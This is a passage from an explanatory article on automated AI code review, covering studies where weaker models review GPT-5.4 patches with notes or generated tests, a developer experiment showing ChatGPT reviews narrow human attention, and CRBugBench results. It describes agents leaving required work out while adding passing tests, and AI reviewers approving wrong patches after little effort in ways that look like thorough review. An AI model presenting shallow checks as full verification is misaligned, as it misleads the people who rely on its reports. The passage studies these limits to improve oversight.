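An automated reviewer can also approve a patch after very little work. At its low effort setting, Opus approved 18 patches without using any of the extra reasoning that the setting controls, and six of those patches were wrong. On the review page, such an approval might look the same as one that followed an hour of testing.

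### Extra notes or a test result?

A reviewer could receive more than the diff. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested which additions help by having deliberately weaker models review 154 patches by GPT-5.4. The benchmark's official tests showed that 101 of the patches were defective, and in 76 the agent had left out something the task required.

In one example, Django was supposed to reject any value other than `True` or `False` for a certain filter. The agent added this condition:

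```python
self.rhs not in (True, False)
```

It looks right, and the agent had added a test, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so the code still accepted 1.

Given only the patch, the smallest reviewer approved all nine incomplete patches in an initial set of 32. GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defects and rejected almost no correct patches. The researchers then added organised notes, such as how the patch covered each requirement and what might be missing, without checking whether the notes were true. With the notes, GPT-4.1 caught 91% of the defects in the initial set but also rejected 86% of the correct patches, so the notes mostly made it more likely to reject any patch, correct or not.

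On the other 122 patches, GPT-4.1 with notes caught 69% of the defects and rejected 62% of the correct patches. When it received the official test results instead of notes, it judged every patch correctly. Those tests also defined which patches were correct, so the reviewer had in effect received the answer, and Guo and colleagues present its score as an upper limit. The score shows that even a fairly weak model can use a decisive result, though one of the six models still rejected 47% of the correct patches.

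In practice, nobody has the official tests, so the researchers had a model write a test from the task description and the patch. They kept the test only if it failed on the pre-patch code, which ensures that it checks something the patch was supposed to change. Combined with simple automatic checks and a small AI reviewer for the undecided cases, this method caught 76% of the defects but rejected 66% of the correct patches. Most of the false rejections came from the AI reviewer.

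About 30% of the patches that changed any code were correct. Patches that passed a generated test were also correct 30% of the time, so a pass provided almost no information. When a generated test still failed after the patch, the patch was defective 82% of the time. A failure was therefore somewhat more useful, and it also gives a person something definite to investigate.

### What happens to the person who reads the AI's review?

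An automated review can also change how carefully people inspect code. In a controlled experiment, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, 2024) asked 29 experienced developers to review small Java and Python programs that contained planted problems. Each developer worked in up to three conditions: with no help, with a ChatGPT review, and with a review that the researchers presented as automatic and that listed every planted problem.

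Developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT had raised. They mostly concentrated on the lines the review mentioned, whereas developers without a review commented on a much wider range of places. Those who started from ChatGPT's review reported more minor problems, but not a greater number of serious ones. They were no more confident and no faster. Even the complete review saved no time, because developers still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

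*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) overstates this result by saying it shows that AI reviews are counterproductive, since the developers with ChatGPT's help didn't find fewer serious problems overall. But their attention did narrow, which could matter more in a large pull request. If a tool posts eight comments on the tracking page, a reviewer may spend the available time there and never open the settings file.

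The experiment used GPT-4 and whole programs of at most 528 lines, not diffs. A current model would probably point people to more of the serious problems, but they might also trust it more and so pay even less attention to the lines it didn't comment on.

### When does automated review add something?

An automated reviewer can read 6,000 lines at any hour, for a few dollars at most. It reads every line it receives, including those in files that a person would leave collapsed. But in CRBugBench, the collection of confirmed bugs described earlier, AI reviewers were clearly worse at finding bugs in larger diffs.

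Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best AI reviewer together would find 82.1% of the bugs in CRBugBench, which they built, compared with 71.9% for the AI alone. This assumes that people would still find everything they found without help. The ChatGPT experiment gives some reason to doubt that, so it may be better for people to read the riskiest files before opening the AI's comments.

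The AI reviewer also needs some independence from the author. In one CRBugBench task, the description and a code comment both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The condition didn't do that, but all the models endorsed it. A team could have the reviewer assess the code before it sees the description, then compare its assessment with the description. The reviewer would still need the original request to tell whether something was missing.

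A review comment is most valuable when a person can check it quickly. In the Claude 5.5 study, 216 of the 232 reviews that rejected a patch included a specific input and its result, or a command and its output. A reader can rerun these examples without trusting the model.

For `open_parcels`, a general request to review the pull request may produce comments on the new tracking page. Asking the tool to find all code that uses the function's return value and run it for a customer with no parcels would be better. If the tool reports that the weekly email stops with a `TypeError`, the reviewer learns of a failure that neither the diff nor the description showed, and can run the same command to confirm it.
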